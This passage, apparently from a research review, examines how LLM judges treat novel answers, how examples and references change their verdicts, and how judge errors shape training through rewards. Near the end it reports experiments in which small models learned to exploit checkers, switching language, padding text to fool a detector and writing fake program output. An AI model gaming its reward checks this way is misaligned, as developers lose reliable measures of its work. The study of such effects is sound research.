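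In the main experiment, judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 judge-dataset pairs when given five examples, compared with 37.3% when given none. The effect again varied by task. On the Loneliness dataset, where human agreement was 0.90, examples raised the agreement score of all 11 judges. On SummEval, where people rate summaries, examples lowered it for eight of the 11. Examples may be more useful where people share a clear standard than where many different outputs are acceptable, but this compares only two datasets, and several of the drops were tiny.

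The levelling off after about five examples is mild evidence against a large coverage effect. In the canteen model, going from five random references to 15 would cut the uncovered share from 28% to 9% and prevent about 4 or 5 false rejections per 100 valid answers. But Omar and colleagues' judges mostly assigned labels or ratings to existing material, which is quite different from deciding whether a new proposal is acceptable. Unusual items may also be too rare to affect the overall result.

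### Choosing the examples

Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, found much larger gains, probably because their examples were graded answers to the same question. They gave the judge either no examples, five random ones or the five most similar to the answer it was grading, measured by vector distance. The prompt had no reference solution, but an example with full marks could serve as one. The table shows GPT-4o's error on a 100-point scale, with extra weight on large mistakes.

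| Dataset | No examples | Five random | Five most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (data structures course) | 20.55 | 14.94 | 11.73 |
| SAF (communication networks) | 26.80 | 21.32 | 18.62 |
| SciEntsBank (science) | 31.79 | 27.99 | 25.16 |

GPT-4 showed the same order on all three datasets. The only exception was o1-preview on SAF, where its error was slightly higher with similar examples than with random ones. However, Zhao and colleagues tested o1-preview on only 200 answers per dataset.

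Retrieving examples by similarity probably helps novel answers least. This is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues report errors only for all answers together. For a common answer, the search finds near-copies, and the judge can almost reuse their marks. But even the closest examples to an unusual answer may not be very similar, and they may share its wording without sharing its idea. When the judge grades "Hold the long break before lunch", the search might return "Make the lunch break longer", which got 2 out of 10 because it wouldn't reduce waste. The judge could easily give the better proposal a low mark too.

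The number of graded answers also limits the method. The Texas dataset has about 30 for each question. If a kind of answer makes up 5% of all answers, there is a 21% chance that a pool of 30 contains none of it. For a kind that makes up 1%, the chance is 74%. When the pool does contain one match, the similarity search has a clear advantage over picking five examples at random, which would include the match only a sixth of the time. The method should therefore work for uncommon answers but fail on kinds that nobody has graded before. Zhao and colleagues could test this by comparing the judge's error with the distance to the nearest graded answer, which the search already computes.

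Deliberately choosing varied examples brought little benefit when Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked judges to highlight the passages of Wikipedia articles relevant to a search query. They gave GPT-4o-mini articles that two other models had handled badly, always with six examples, and measured precision, the share of the highlighted text that human assessors had also highlighted.

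| The six examples | Precision, 2009 collection | Precision, 2010 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three sets picked without regard to relevance | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Little of each article relevant | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Much of each article relevant | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| A balanced mix | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Changing which examples the judge saw, but not how many, changed its precision by a factor of two. Saha and colleagues think that examples with little relevant text taught the judge to pick out a short passage from related but irrelevant material. Earlier judges had generally been less precise on articles with little relevant text, so the difficult articles probably resembled these examples. The examples may also simply have made the judge highlight less, which often raises precision but misses more of the relevant text.

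The examples in the balanced mix differed only in how much of each article was relevant, so the result is weak evidence about variety in content. It does suggest that examples matched to a known difficulty can work better than a varied set. Developers can match examples to cases they know go wrong, but not to a good answer that nobody has thought of.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge of short stories built from 97 older stories that people had rated on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. The researchers set aside a fifth of the stories, grouped that fifth by patterns of scores, and picked representative stories from the groups as examples. These examples cover the score scale, but all the high-scoring ones could still be the same sort of story.

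The average rank correlation between Llama 3.1 70B's scores and the human ratings was 0.573 with five of these examples, 0.606 with seven, and 0.578 with ten. The researchers tested on fewer than 80 stories, so these differences could easily be due to chance. They also didn't compare their selection with a random one, so the benefit of the added variety is unknown.

The final judge combined several models, each scoring the quality on which it had agreed most with people. On 60 pairs of new stories, it preferred the one by a reasoning model 98.3% of the time, while human readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. The readers often disagreed with one another, so their votes aren't a firm standard for each pair. But even with examples that covered the range of scores, the judge was far more one-sided than the readers.

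### Several references for one question

The coverage model applies most directly when a question has several references. One option is to put them all into a single prompt. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) had LLM judges compare short factual answers with references. After reading a sample of each judge's mistakes, they reported that the judges struggled with questions that had multiple reference answers, especially in the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

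This observation comes from examining judges' errors rather than from comparing one reference with several, so the extra references may not be the cause. Most answers in TriviaQA were correct, which makes some agreement statistics look poor even when a judge makes few mistakes. TriviaQA's multiple references are also mostly different names for the same thing. A judge that does badly with a list of names might do even worse with a list of different ideas, or it might do better if different ideas are easier to tell apart.

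Another option is to run the judge once with each reference and combine the verdicts. The rule for combining them then matters a great deal. Suppose the canteen's three references concern portions, the menu and the timetable, and the judge has to assess the earlier break, which resembles only the last. With the same rates as before, it rejects the proposal 5% of the time when it sees the timetable reference and 30% of the time when it sees either of the others. Suppose it also accepts an invalid proposal 5% of the time, whichever reference it sees. If the errors are independent, three rules give these results:

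| Rule | Earlier break rejected | Invalid proposal accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the closest reference | 5% | 5% |
| Accept if at least two of three verdicts accept | 11% | 0.7% |
| Accept if any verdict accepts | 0.5% | 14% |

A majority vote across three references brings back the penalty on novel answers, because it can reject a proposal that resembles only one of them. Accepting a proposal on any positive verdict protects unusual answers but lets through far more bad ones. *RefGrader* instead matches each proof to its closest known solution, though it can pick the wrong one.

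Badshah and Sajjad's simplest baseline used no LLM and accepted an answer if it contained any of the references word for word. It wrongly accepted only 11 answers but rejected many correct ones that were worded differently. Accepting an answer that matches any reference is therefore fairly safe when the matching is strict, but strict matching is of little use for open-ended proposals.

Voting over several judges that share one reference is a poor substitute for voting over several references. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, two judges with a shared reference agreed 81.4% of the time on average, up from 76.6% without one. Most of this rise probably reflects better accuracy. A rough calculation from the accuracy figures suggests that when one judge chose the wrong answer, another made the same mistake a little over half the time, both with and without the reference.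 If the reference caused a shared mistake, adding more judges would often add votes for that mistake.

None of these experiments varies the number and the variety of examples separately and checks the verdicts on answers that people have confirmed to be both valid and unusual. A small experiment could do this with three prompts for the canteen: one with four references about portions, one with four references of different kinds and one with ten about portions. With each prompt, the judges would assess the same valid proposals about trays and leftovers, neither of which the four varied references would cover. If the varied references still reduced false rejections, the judge would have generalized from them that acceptable answers can differ, which the coverage model doesn't allow for. If ten portion references caused more false rejections than four, repeating one kind of answer would be making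 the judge less likely to accept others.

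## Judging creative work with and without examples

A proposal for the school canteen only has to work, but a story should also be original, so a judge that penalizes novelty would mark a story down for a quality it should reward. Some of that penalty could exist even when the judge sees no examples, and D(0) measures that part.

### A taste for predictable text

Researchers often measure how conventional a text is by its typicality, meaning how predictable it is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each token that comes next. The text's surprise score is

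s = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 50%, s would be 0.69. At 25% it would be 1.39. The lower the score, the more typical the text.

Typicality may be one reason judges favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families chose between answers that the same families had written to general questions. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. Answers from a judge's own family had an average surprise score of 0.69, compared with 1.38 for the rest, so each token was about twice as probable to that judge. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. Adding people's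 blind verdicts on some of the answers didn't shrink it at all.

This suggests that judges have some preference for familiar text even without a reference. But Awuni and colleagues don't treat the 61% as a causal estimate, and they didn't examine whether the less typical answers were more original.

### Stories by people and by models

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) took 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote another 100 for different prompts. Llama 3.3 70B scored every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. It received the story and a definition of one quality at a time, with no examples and no indication of who had written the story. A group of 115 volunteers rated the same stories, also without knowing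 their source.

| Quality | Volunteers: human stories | Volunteers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The volunteers' average scores for the two groups didn't differ reliably on any of these four qualities. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all four and gave every AI story full marks for originality and creativity. It rated the AI stories 0.70 points higher on novelty, compared with 0.15 points for the volunteers.

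This is a kind of penalty, because the judge rated the human stories lower relative to the others than the volunteers' ratings justify. But Tutone and colleagues grouped the stories by author, not by how unusual they were. The penalty is also only relative, because the judge scored the human stories far higher than the volunteers did. A story that got 4.9 for creativity would pass almost any cut-off but would lose to stories that got 5.

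Tutone and colleagues call the pattern self-preference, but none of the five writers was a Llama model, so the judge seems to favour the style of AI writing in general. The volunteers may also have missed some of the difference in style. About nine in ten were native Italian speakers and could choose to read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read the Italian version was rating a model's wording.

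The judge's scores for all 11 qualities, including novelty and originality, fell as the surprise score rose. The volunteers also slightly preferred predictable text. Their ratings of how well a story achieved its aim correlated at −0.23 with its unpredictability. Among the AI stories alone, the judge's scores rose very slightly with unpredictability, but it had given so many of them a 5 that the scores varied little.

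In the study, the judge's surprise scores for the human-written stories had a Kendall's tau of 0.01 with the volunteers' ratings, so the two rankings were practically unrelated. Tau was 0.23 for creativity and highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which covers detail and depth. A judge that disliked surprising stories would have produced a negative tau, so 0.01 is evidence of poor agreement rather than a penalty. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each story had only about two human ratings on average and the judge put most of its surprise scores near the top of the scale.

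Wording can raise originality scores even when the idea stays the same. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban compared answers from seven models and 30 people on a version of the alternative-uses task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. On four automatic scorers, the models' answers scored higher for originality by a median of 1.46 standard deviations. When the researchers reworded these answers in a more human style, cutting the verbosity but keeping the ideas, the lead fell to 0.80.

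A little under half of the models' apparent originality came from their phrasing. A person who had the same idea but wrote it plainly would presumably get a lower score. However, two of the four scorers were models trained for this task and the other two measured distance in meaning, so the result may not carry over to an LLM prompted to judge. The result shows a bias towards a style, but the researchers didn't test whether the scorers penalized valid but unusual ideas.

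### Two model families through training

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model goes through further training to become an assistant, which tends to make its writing more uniform. Researchers think this is partly because people prefer familiar text when they rank answers. The same training could also teach a model to reward predictable writing when it judges other text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two open families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training.

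The models at each stage wrote a total of 1,389 very short stories for ten prompts. Training made the writing more predictable. The trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those of the OLMo-2 base model (the model before any assistant training), as measured with the other family's base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%.

Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini didn't ask for a written verdict. They ended the prompt just before the answer and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B". They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the results and fitted

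p = a + b(s_x − s_y) + c(ln length_x − ln length_y)

Here p is the judge's probability of choosing story x over story y, s_x and s_y are the stories' surprise scores, and the last term allows for a preference for longer or shorter stories. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. If training had taught the judges this taste, b would become more negative from stage to stage. When the prompt asked which story was better, the slopes were:

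| Stage of training | OLMo-2 judge | Zephyr judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| After imitating example answers | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| After learning from ranked answers | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.069 | – |

The two stories in the average pair shown to the OLMo-2 judges differed by 0.40 in surprise score. On such a pair, the base model favored the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points and the final model by about 2.8. Zephyr's estimates moved the other way.

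With only ten prompts, these estimates are uncertain, so the researchers calculated how large a shift they could have missed. They resampled the prompts 5,000 times, refitting the base judge and the trained judge on the same sample each time, and used the 95th percentile of the estimated shifts as an upper bound. On the average pair, this bound was at most 2.7 percentage points for any trained judge. For pairs at the 90th percentile of difference in surprise, it was 4.9 points for OLMo-2 and 4.3 for Zephyr. On those pairs, training might therefore have raised how often a judge chose the predictable story from 50% to about 55%, but probably no further.

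This bound covers only the change during training, not a preference for predictable stories that a judge could have had from the start, as the OLMo-2 base model seems to. The result is therefore compatible with that of Tutone and colleagues, who measured the preferences of a single finished judge, ten times larger, on both human and AI stories.

The regression also doesn't measure a penalty on good unusual stories, because nobody rated the quality of the 1,389 stories. In a failed attempt to vary predictability alone, the researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable one in six, so a judge with the same preference might be right. Each pair in the main experiment also compared stories from two different stages of training. When the researchers controlled for stage, some of the slopes changed sign, so they make no claim about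 whether the judges prefer more or less predictable stories.

### "Better" and "more creative"

Changing one word had a much larger effect. Before the main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table gives the share of 60 pairs in which each judge chose the real story.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
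|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, three trained stages | 47–48% | 97–98% |
| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after learning from ranked answers | 40% | 98% |

Both base models passed with either word, but every trained judge failed when asked about creativity. Most of them answered "A" regardless of the order. The Zephyr model trained on example answers instead chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, with nearly all of its probability on the two answer letters. The researchers think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", with no requirement that the text make sense.

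In this error, the judges accepted text that was novel but worthless, which is the opposite of a novelty penalty. Scrambled text is an extreme case, and the same judges' choices varied more sensibly on pairs of real stories. But the result suggests that a developer who tries to offset a novelty penalty by asking a small judge to favor creativity could reward nonsense. The judges were also poor at detecting whether a story fitted its prompt. Even when asked which story was better, they preferred the one written for the right prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

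### Literary translation

The clearest sign that LLM judges penalize novel work when they have no reference comes from translation. In *Creativity Bias*, Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026) collected three translations each of passages from poems, short stories and thrillers: one by a professional, one by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's version edited by a professional. They marked the parts of each passage with no routine translation, such as idioms and metaphors. Specialists then classified each translation of these parts as a reproduction, which keeps the form and meaning of the original, or a creative shift, which departs from it. For example, where an English story has "Sally had emerged from her book", GPT-4o wrote in Catalan that she had come out, while the professional wrote that she had lifted her head.

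Creative shifts count only if the translation is also good, so the researchers combined them with professional translators' notes on errors:

creativity index = 100 × [creative shifts / difficult parts − (error points − bonus points) / words in the original]

Error points depend on how serious the error is, and bonus points reward especially good solutions. Suppose a 150-word passage has 20 difficult parts, and its translation contains eight creative shifts and three error points. Its index is 40 − 2 = 38. If a judge mistakes two of the creative shifts for errors worth five points each, the index falls to about 31.

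The judge, GPT-5.2, wrongly marked creative solutions as errors. Compared with the professionals, it also found significantly more errors in the human translations and significantly fewer in the machine translations. Gerrits and colleagues used the human translations as references for older metrics such as BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, but their account of the judge's prompts mentions no reference. The judge therefore seems to have penalized creative solutions even without reference examples (k = 0). These solutions all departed from the original text, not from an example answer.

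The results in *Creativity Bias* cover only 27 translations of passages that average about 150 words. The translators who noted the errors had also produced the human translations, and they may have gone easy on their own work. In that case, some of the judge's extra errors would be real. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024) also reports that judges undervalue professional translations. GEMBA-MQM, a metric that has an LLM list a translation's errors, scored professional translations above LLM output only 9.6% of the time.

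Giving the judge a reference may help it recognise good solutions. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) studied 71 lines from Soviet film comedies that Russian speakers still quote as jokes. An online poll, not the researchers, picked the lines. For each line, the researchers prepared a reference translation and a short explanation of why the line is hard to translate, and a human expert approved both. A judge that scored the lines one by one with this material tracked human judgments, but a judge that read the whole translation didn't, and neither did automatic metrics without references.

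This is evidence about agreement, and the reference may not explain all of the difference. The successful judge also looked at one line at a time and used the explanations, and either of these could account for much of it.

One of the lines shows how a reference could still mislead a judge. A kindergarten director dressed as a wolf introduces himself to the children with a menacing rhyme. The approved translation, "I'm the Big Bad Wolf, and I know a piglet or two!", doesn't rhyme, because the researchers hadn't found a rhyme that worked. After reading the explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 produced one that pairs "gruff" with "stuff", which Zamaraeva and colleagues think a professional translator would be glad to have. A judge that treats the approved translation as the target could fault the new line for departing from it, even though the new line rhymes, as the original does.

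### Scored examples of creative writing

Scored examples seem to do little for judges of creative writing. For *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected 200 very short literary texts in Persian, half by people and half by GPT-3.5, on themes such as love and despair. Five people rated each text from 1 to 3 on six qualities. In pilot tests with several judges, adding human-scored examples to the prompt generally lowered the correlation with these ratings. The researchers continued with GPT-4.1, which had done best with examples, and tried three sets:

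- texts with the highest human scores
- texts with the lowest human scores
- a mix of high, medium and low scores

The mixed set of examples worked best, but GPT-4.1's scores stayed largely the same as without examples and in several cases agreed less well with the human ratings. With the mixed set, the Spearman correlation between GPT-4.1's scores and the human ratings was 0.34 for both originality and overall creativity. Without examples, the average correlation across seven judges was about 0.40 for originality and 0.27 for overall creativity. Comparing one judge with the average of seven is imprecise, but these figures show no sign of a large effect in either direction.

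Examples shifted the marks far more on the Durham physics essays, but a three-step scale leaves less room for marks to move. The five raters' average had a reliability of about 0.40 for originality, so even a perfect judge could expect a correlation with it of only about 0.63. Rewording the questions mattered more than the examples did. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the question about fluency, by which they mean the number of ideas in a text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores correlated at just 0.33 with its old ones.

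The *CLIN* experiment measured agreement across all the texts and found it poor both with and without examples. This measure can't show whether the examples made the judge harsher on texts unlike them. The set of low-scoring texts would be worth re-examining for this effect. If the judge learned from that set what bad writing looks like, it might even have scored unusual texts higher.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, also found no benefit from examples. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one or two creative and uncreative examples on several tasks, including judging film plots and solutions to practical problems, but they report no figures for this comparison. The models performed best when given a rubric and told to analyse the text first, so the main tests used both, without examples.

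In the test on film plots, the researchers treated 150 plots by people as creative and 150 by language models as uncreative. This shortcut was reasonable because annotators had found the human plot more creative in 88 of 100 sampled pairs. A plot counted as judged creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three human plots and no model plots met that standard.

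Most of the 98% false-rejection rate comes from the cut-off rather than from a penalty on creative work. The judge tended to score the human plots higher, with an average of 2.69 compared with 2.02 for the model-written ones. The prompt also told it to be "a rigorous reviewer". Based on the averages and the spread of the scores, a cut-off of about 2.3 would sort roughly 70% of each group correctly. D can't be calculated from this test because it includes no conventional plots that count as valid.

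This judge's preference for human plots also shows that judges don't always favour AI fiction. Lu and colleagues compared human-written film plots with the work of older models, whereas Tutone and colleagues compared amateur stories with the work of newer ones. People clearly preferred the human writing in Lu and colleagues' comparison, and so did the judge.

Noise may have hidden a small effect of the examples. Lu and colleagues had Claude judge 20 problem solutions three times each, and it gave the same verdict all three times for only 40% of them. On the same type of task, asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" produced contradictory verdicts for about 20% of the solutions.

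### A published story as the yardstick

References have helped in one experiment on fiction, which builds on the Torrance Test of Creative Writing from *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023). The test has 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, such as whether it avoids clichés and whether its ending feels earned. Ten creative writers applied it to 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 that models had written from the same plots. The *New Yorker* stories passed on three to ten times as many questions as the models' stories. When language models applied the test, none of their results correlated positively with the ten writers'.

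Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, reused these stories but replaced the yes-or-no questions with comparisons. Their method has four steps:

1. The judge reads a model's story alongside the *New Yorker* story with the same plot, and writes a short analysis of both with one of the 14 questions in mind.
2. It rates the model's story from −2 (significantly worse) to +2 (significantly better).
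3. It repeats the comparison with the stories in the opposite order, and the two ratings are added.
4. The story passes that question if the sum is at least −2, and its total score is the number of questions it passes.

A story that is judged slightly worse than the *New Yorker* story in both orders gets −1 twice and still passes. Li and colleagues chose this lenient cut-off because the published stories are far above the minimum standard.

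For each plot, the judges' order of the three model-written stories was closer on average to the experts' order with the new method than with the original questions. Claude 3.5's average Spearman correlation with the experts rose from 0.14 to 0.49, and GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.38. Claude put 75% of the pairs in the right order, up from 64%. With 12 plots and three pairs for each, that is 27 of 36 pairs instead of 23.

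Most of this gain doesn't need the reference. The new method also asks for a written analysis before the verdict, and Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| With the reference story only | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| With the written analysis only | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| With both | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Once the judge writes an analysis, the reference adds only 0.04 to Claude's correlation and 0.06 to Qwen's. These gains may be overstated, because Li and colleagues picked the cut-off that gave the best results on these same stories. With the other three cut-offs they tried, Claude's correlation was between 0.20 and 0.37, below the 0.45 it reached with no reference. On a second set of 50 texts, with GPT-4's versions as the references, Qwen's correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.68, but GPT-4o's rose only from 0.69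 to 0.70.

The experiment measured agreement, not whether judges penalize novelty, but its design makes such a penalty less likely. The prompt labels the two texts Story A and Story B without identifying the reference, and the judge decides which is better rather than how similar they are. The reference therefore serves as a benchmark for quality. The design also leaves little room for novelty, since every story follows the reference's plot. Li and colleagues warn that reference texts could favour certain styles or cultural norms and disadvantage unconventional writing.

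Comparison with a reference can also lower agreement with humans. Modarres and colleagues had three judges decide whether each Persian text was better or worse than a random text on the same theme. For originality, the correlation with human preferences was between 0.18 and 0.31, whereas it averaged about 0.40 when judges scored texts without a reference. The results depended heavily on which reference was drawn, and none helped consistently. A *New Yorker* story is better than a weak model's story on almost every question, so the judge can measure how far each model story falls short. But random sentences about love vary in quality, so a verdict of only "better" or "worse" depends as much on the reference as on the text.

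## What false rejections do when verdicts become training rewards

When a judge wrongly rejects an unusual story in a test, the only effect is a bad mark for that story, but if the verdict serves as a training reward, it also makes the model less likely to write such a story again. Over thousands of verdicts, a judge that penalizes novelty can narrow the range of answers the model gives.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

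One widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, lists among three foundational ones. It works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A judge or a checking program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.
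4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Suppose a model writes four valid proposals for the school canteen and the judge rejects only the earlier break. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. Subtracting that average gives each accepted proposal +0.25 and the earlier break −0.75, so training pushes against the earlier break three times as hard as it pushes towards any of the others.

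The rewards can also come from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between answers so that it can score new ones. A prompted judge gets its criteria and references in the prompt, whereas a reward model learns its standards during training. A third option, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers instead of scores and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other.

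### Errors that hit all valid answers equally

Let a be the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate, and suppose for now that neither depends on the kind of answer. A valid answer then earns 1 − r on average and an invalid one earns a. The difference is what training learns from:

(1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

This factor is 1 with a perfect judge. With a = 10% and r = 20%, it is 0.7, so the signal is 30% weaker but still favours valid answers. Subtracting the group average leaves the difference unchanged. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that the factor is exact for rewards centred this way, while dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

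In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived that a model improves if this factor is positive, though more slowly, learns nothing if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. In their Python programming experiments, training switched from helping to hurting at zero, as predicted. The two kinds of error had slightly different effects, however. With the factor at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The formula also doesn't account for differences between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which randomly flipping the rewards for 30% of questions made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, although the factor was still 0.4.

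### Errors that hit novel answers harder

Now let the judge accept 95% of familiar valid answers and 60% of novel valid ones. These rates are invented, and the gap between them is a novelty penalty D of 35 points. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight of a kind of answer by exp(0.1 × its average reward). The group average cancels out of the comparison, so after T steps

novel / familiar = (novel / familiar at the start) × exp(−0.1 × T × D)

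If novel answers begin as 20% of the valid ones, the ratio of novel to other valid answers starts at 0.25. After 100 steps it is 0.25 × exp(−3.5), or about 0.0075.

| Training steps | Novel share of valid answers | Valid answers the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12% |
| 20 | 11% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 0.75% | 5.3% |

The last column could mislead a developer who tracks false rejections. They would fall by more than half without any change in the judge, because the model would have almost stopped writing the answers that the judge gets wrong. Even a much smaller penalty, of 5 points, would reduce the novel share to about 13% in 100 steps.

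The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed, that luck in sampling averages out, that rewarding one kind of answer doesn't affect the other, and that nothing keeps the model near its starting point. Many developers do add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, 1/β then replaces 0.1 × T, so the novel share settles at the same 0.75% with β = 0.1 and at 15% with β = 1.

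In this model, a judge with equal error rates would leave the novel share at 20%, but in real training the share may shift. Rad and colleagues found that in their equations for GRPO, the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct answers, even when the judge treats them all alike. This happens because the model samples the common answer more often, so training reinforces it more. A novelty penalty would usually speed up this narrowing. An experiment would need a second run with an even-handed judge to tell the two causes apart.

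Verdicts can also narrow a model by filtering its training data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) tests this on simple statistical distributions. A model was repeatedly refitted to its own output after a verifier selected samples by comparing them with a local reference. When each new batch replaced the old data, the rarest component vanished at the two smaller sample sizes and nearly vanished at the largest. Keeping the old data slowed the loss but didn't prevent it.

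### Which valid answers checkers reject

Whether real judges behave like the invented one depends on their error rates for different kinds of valid answer. The most detailed figures are for rule-based checkers, programs that use fixed rules to compare a final answer with the key. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection was false. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

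The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewritten answers. Within a single checker, the form of the answer mattered just as much. The default setting of the math-verify library rejected 37% of answers that differed from the key only in whitespace or punctuation, such as a final full stop. It also rejected 38% of rewritten sets, but only 0.2% of rewritten square roots and no unreduced fractions. By contrast, a string-comparison checker from the DeepSeek-Math project rejected 4% of the whitespace and punctuation changes and 35% of the square roots. A third program never rejected a correct answer but crashed or failed to return a verdict on 13% of them.

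Those are large and very uneven rates, but they concern novelty of form only. Xin tested no LLM judges and trained no models.

LLM judges handle differences of form much better. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded exam answers against an answer key. On 70,431 runs with whole-number answers that a program could also grade, it was too strict on 0.19% and too lenient on 0.50%. But on a harder set of maths problems that Gupta and Joshi discuss, an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, while a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

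There is less evidence on unusual methods. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the errors by its three best small judges were false acceptances. The false rejections included correct answers to competition maths problems that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations, but the error analysis gives no separate rate for these. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a related error, in which a judge using a rubric demands specific wording or reasoning that the rubric does not require.

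Programs that LLMs write to check answers can be far stricter. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote such programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. On coding tasks, which usually allow many correct solutions, they accepted 40% of the valid ones on average.

None of these results gives separate rates at which an LLM judge rejects valid answers that resemble the reference and valid answers that don't, so the 95% and 60% in the worked case have no measured equivalents. The rates also need to come from answers to the same question, because GRPO compares answers only within one question. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without references that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. If that judge rejects correct answers to a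 hard problem at the same rate whatever method they use, the model learns less from that problem but doesn't shift towards familiar methods.

### Training with a checker that rejects one kind of answer

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what happens when false rejections fall on one kind of answer. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, using a checker they had made reject correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. The models first stopped using that formatting and then improved. They reached about the same final accuracy as with a perfect checker, but took longer to get there.

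In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer in English. At first this meant nearly all correct answers, but the rejection rate fell quickly as the models adapted. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them.

This is good evidence that training moves a model away from whatever kind of valid answer the checker rejects, as the worked case predicts. The rejected kinds differed only in format or language, so the models could easily switch and lost no accuracy. It is only an inference that a model would abandon an unusual method of proof as readily. If it did, accuracy might again recover, because the familiar proof proves the same theorem. For canteen proposals, though, variety is part of what the school wants, and its loss would not show up in an accuracy score.

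False acceptances reduced accuracy far more. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi therefore think it is sound to choose rule-based rewards because they resist such exploits, even though rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The experiments behind this view mainly track accuracy and cover a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 training studies in the review, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

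### Training with a reference-guided judge

The main training evidence for open-ended instructions comes from *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, in which LLM judges chose between answers more accurately when they had a reference. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 60,000 instructions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer for each instruction, for about $40 in total.

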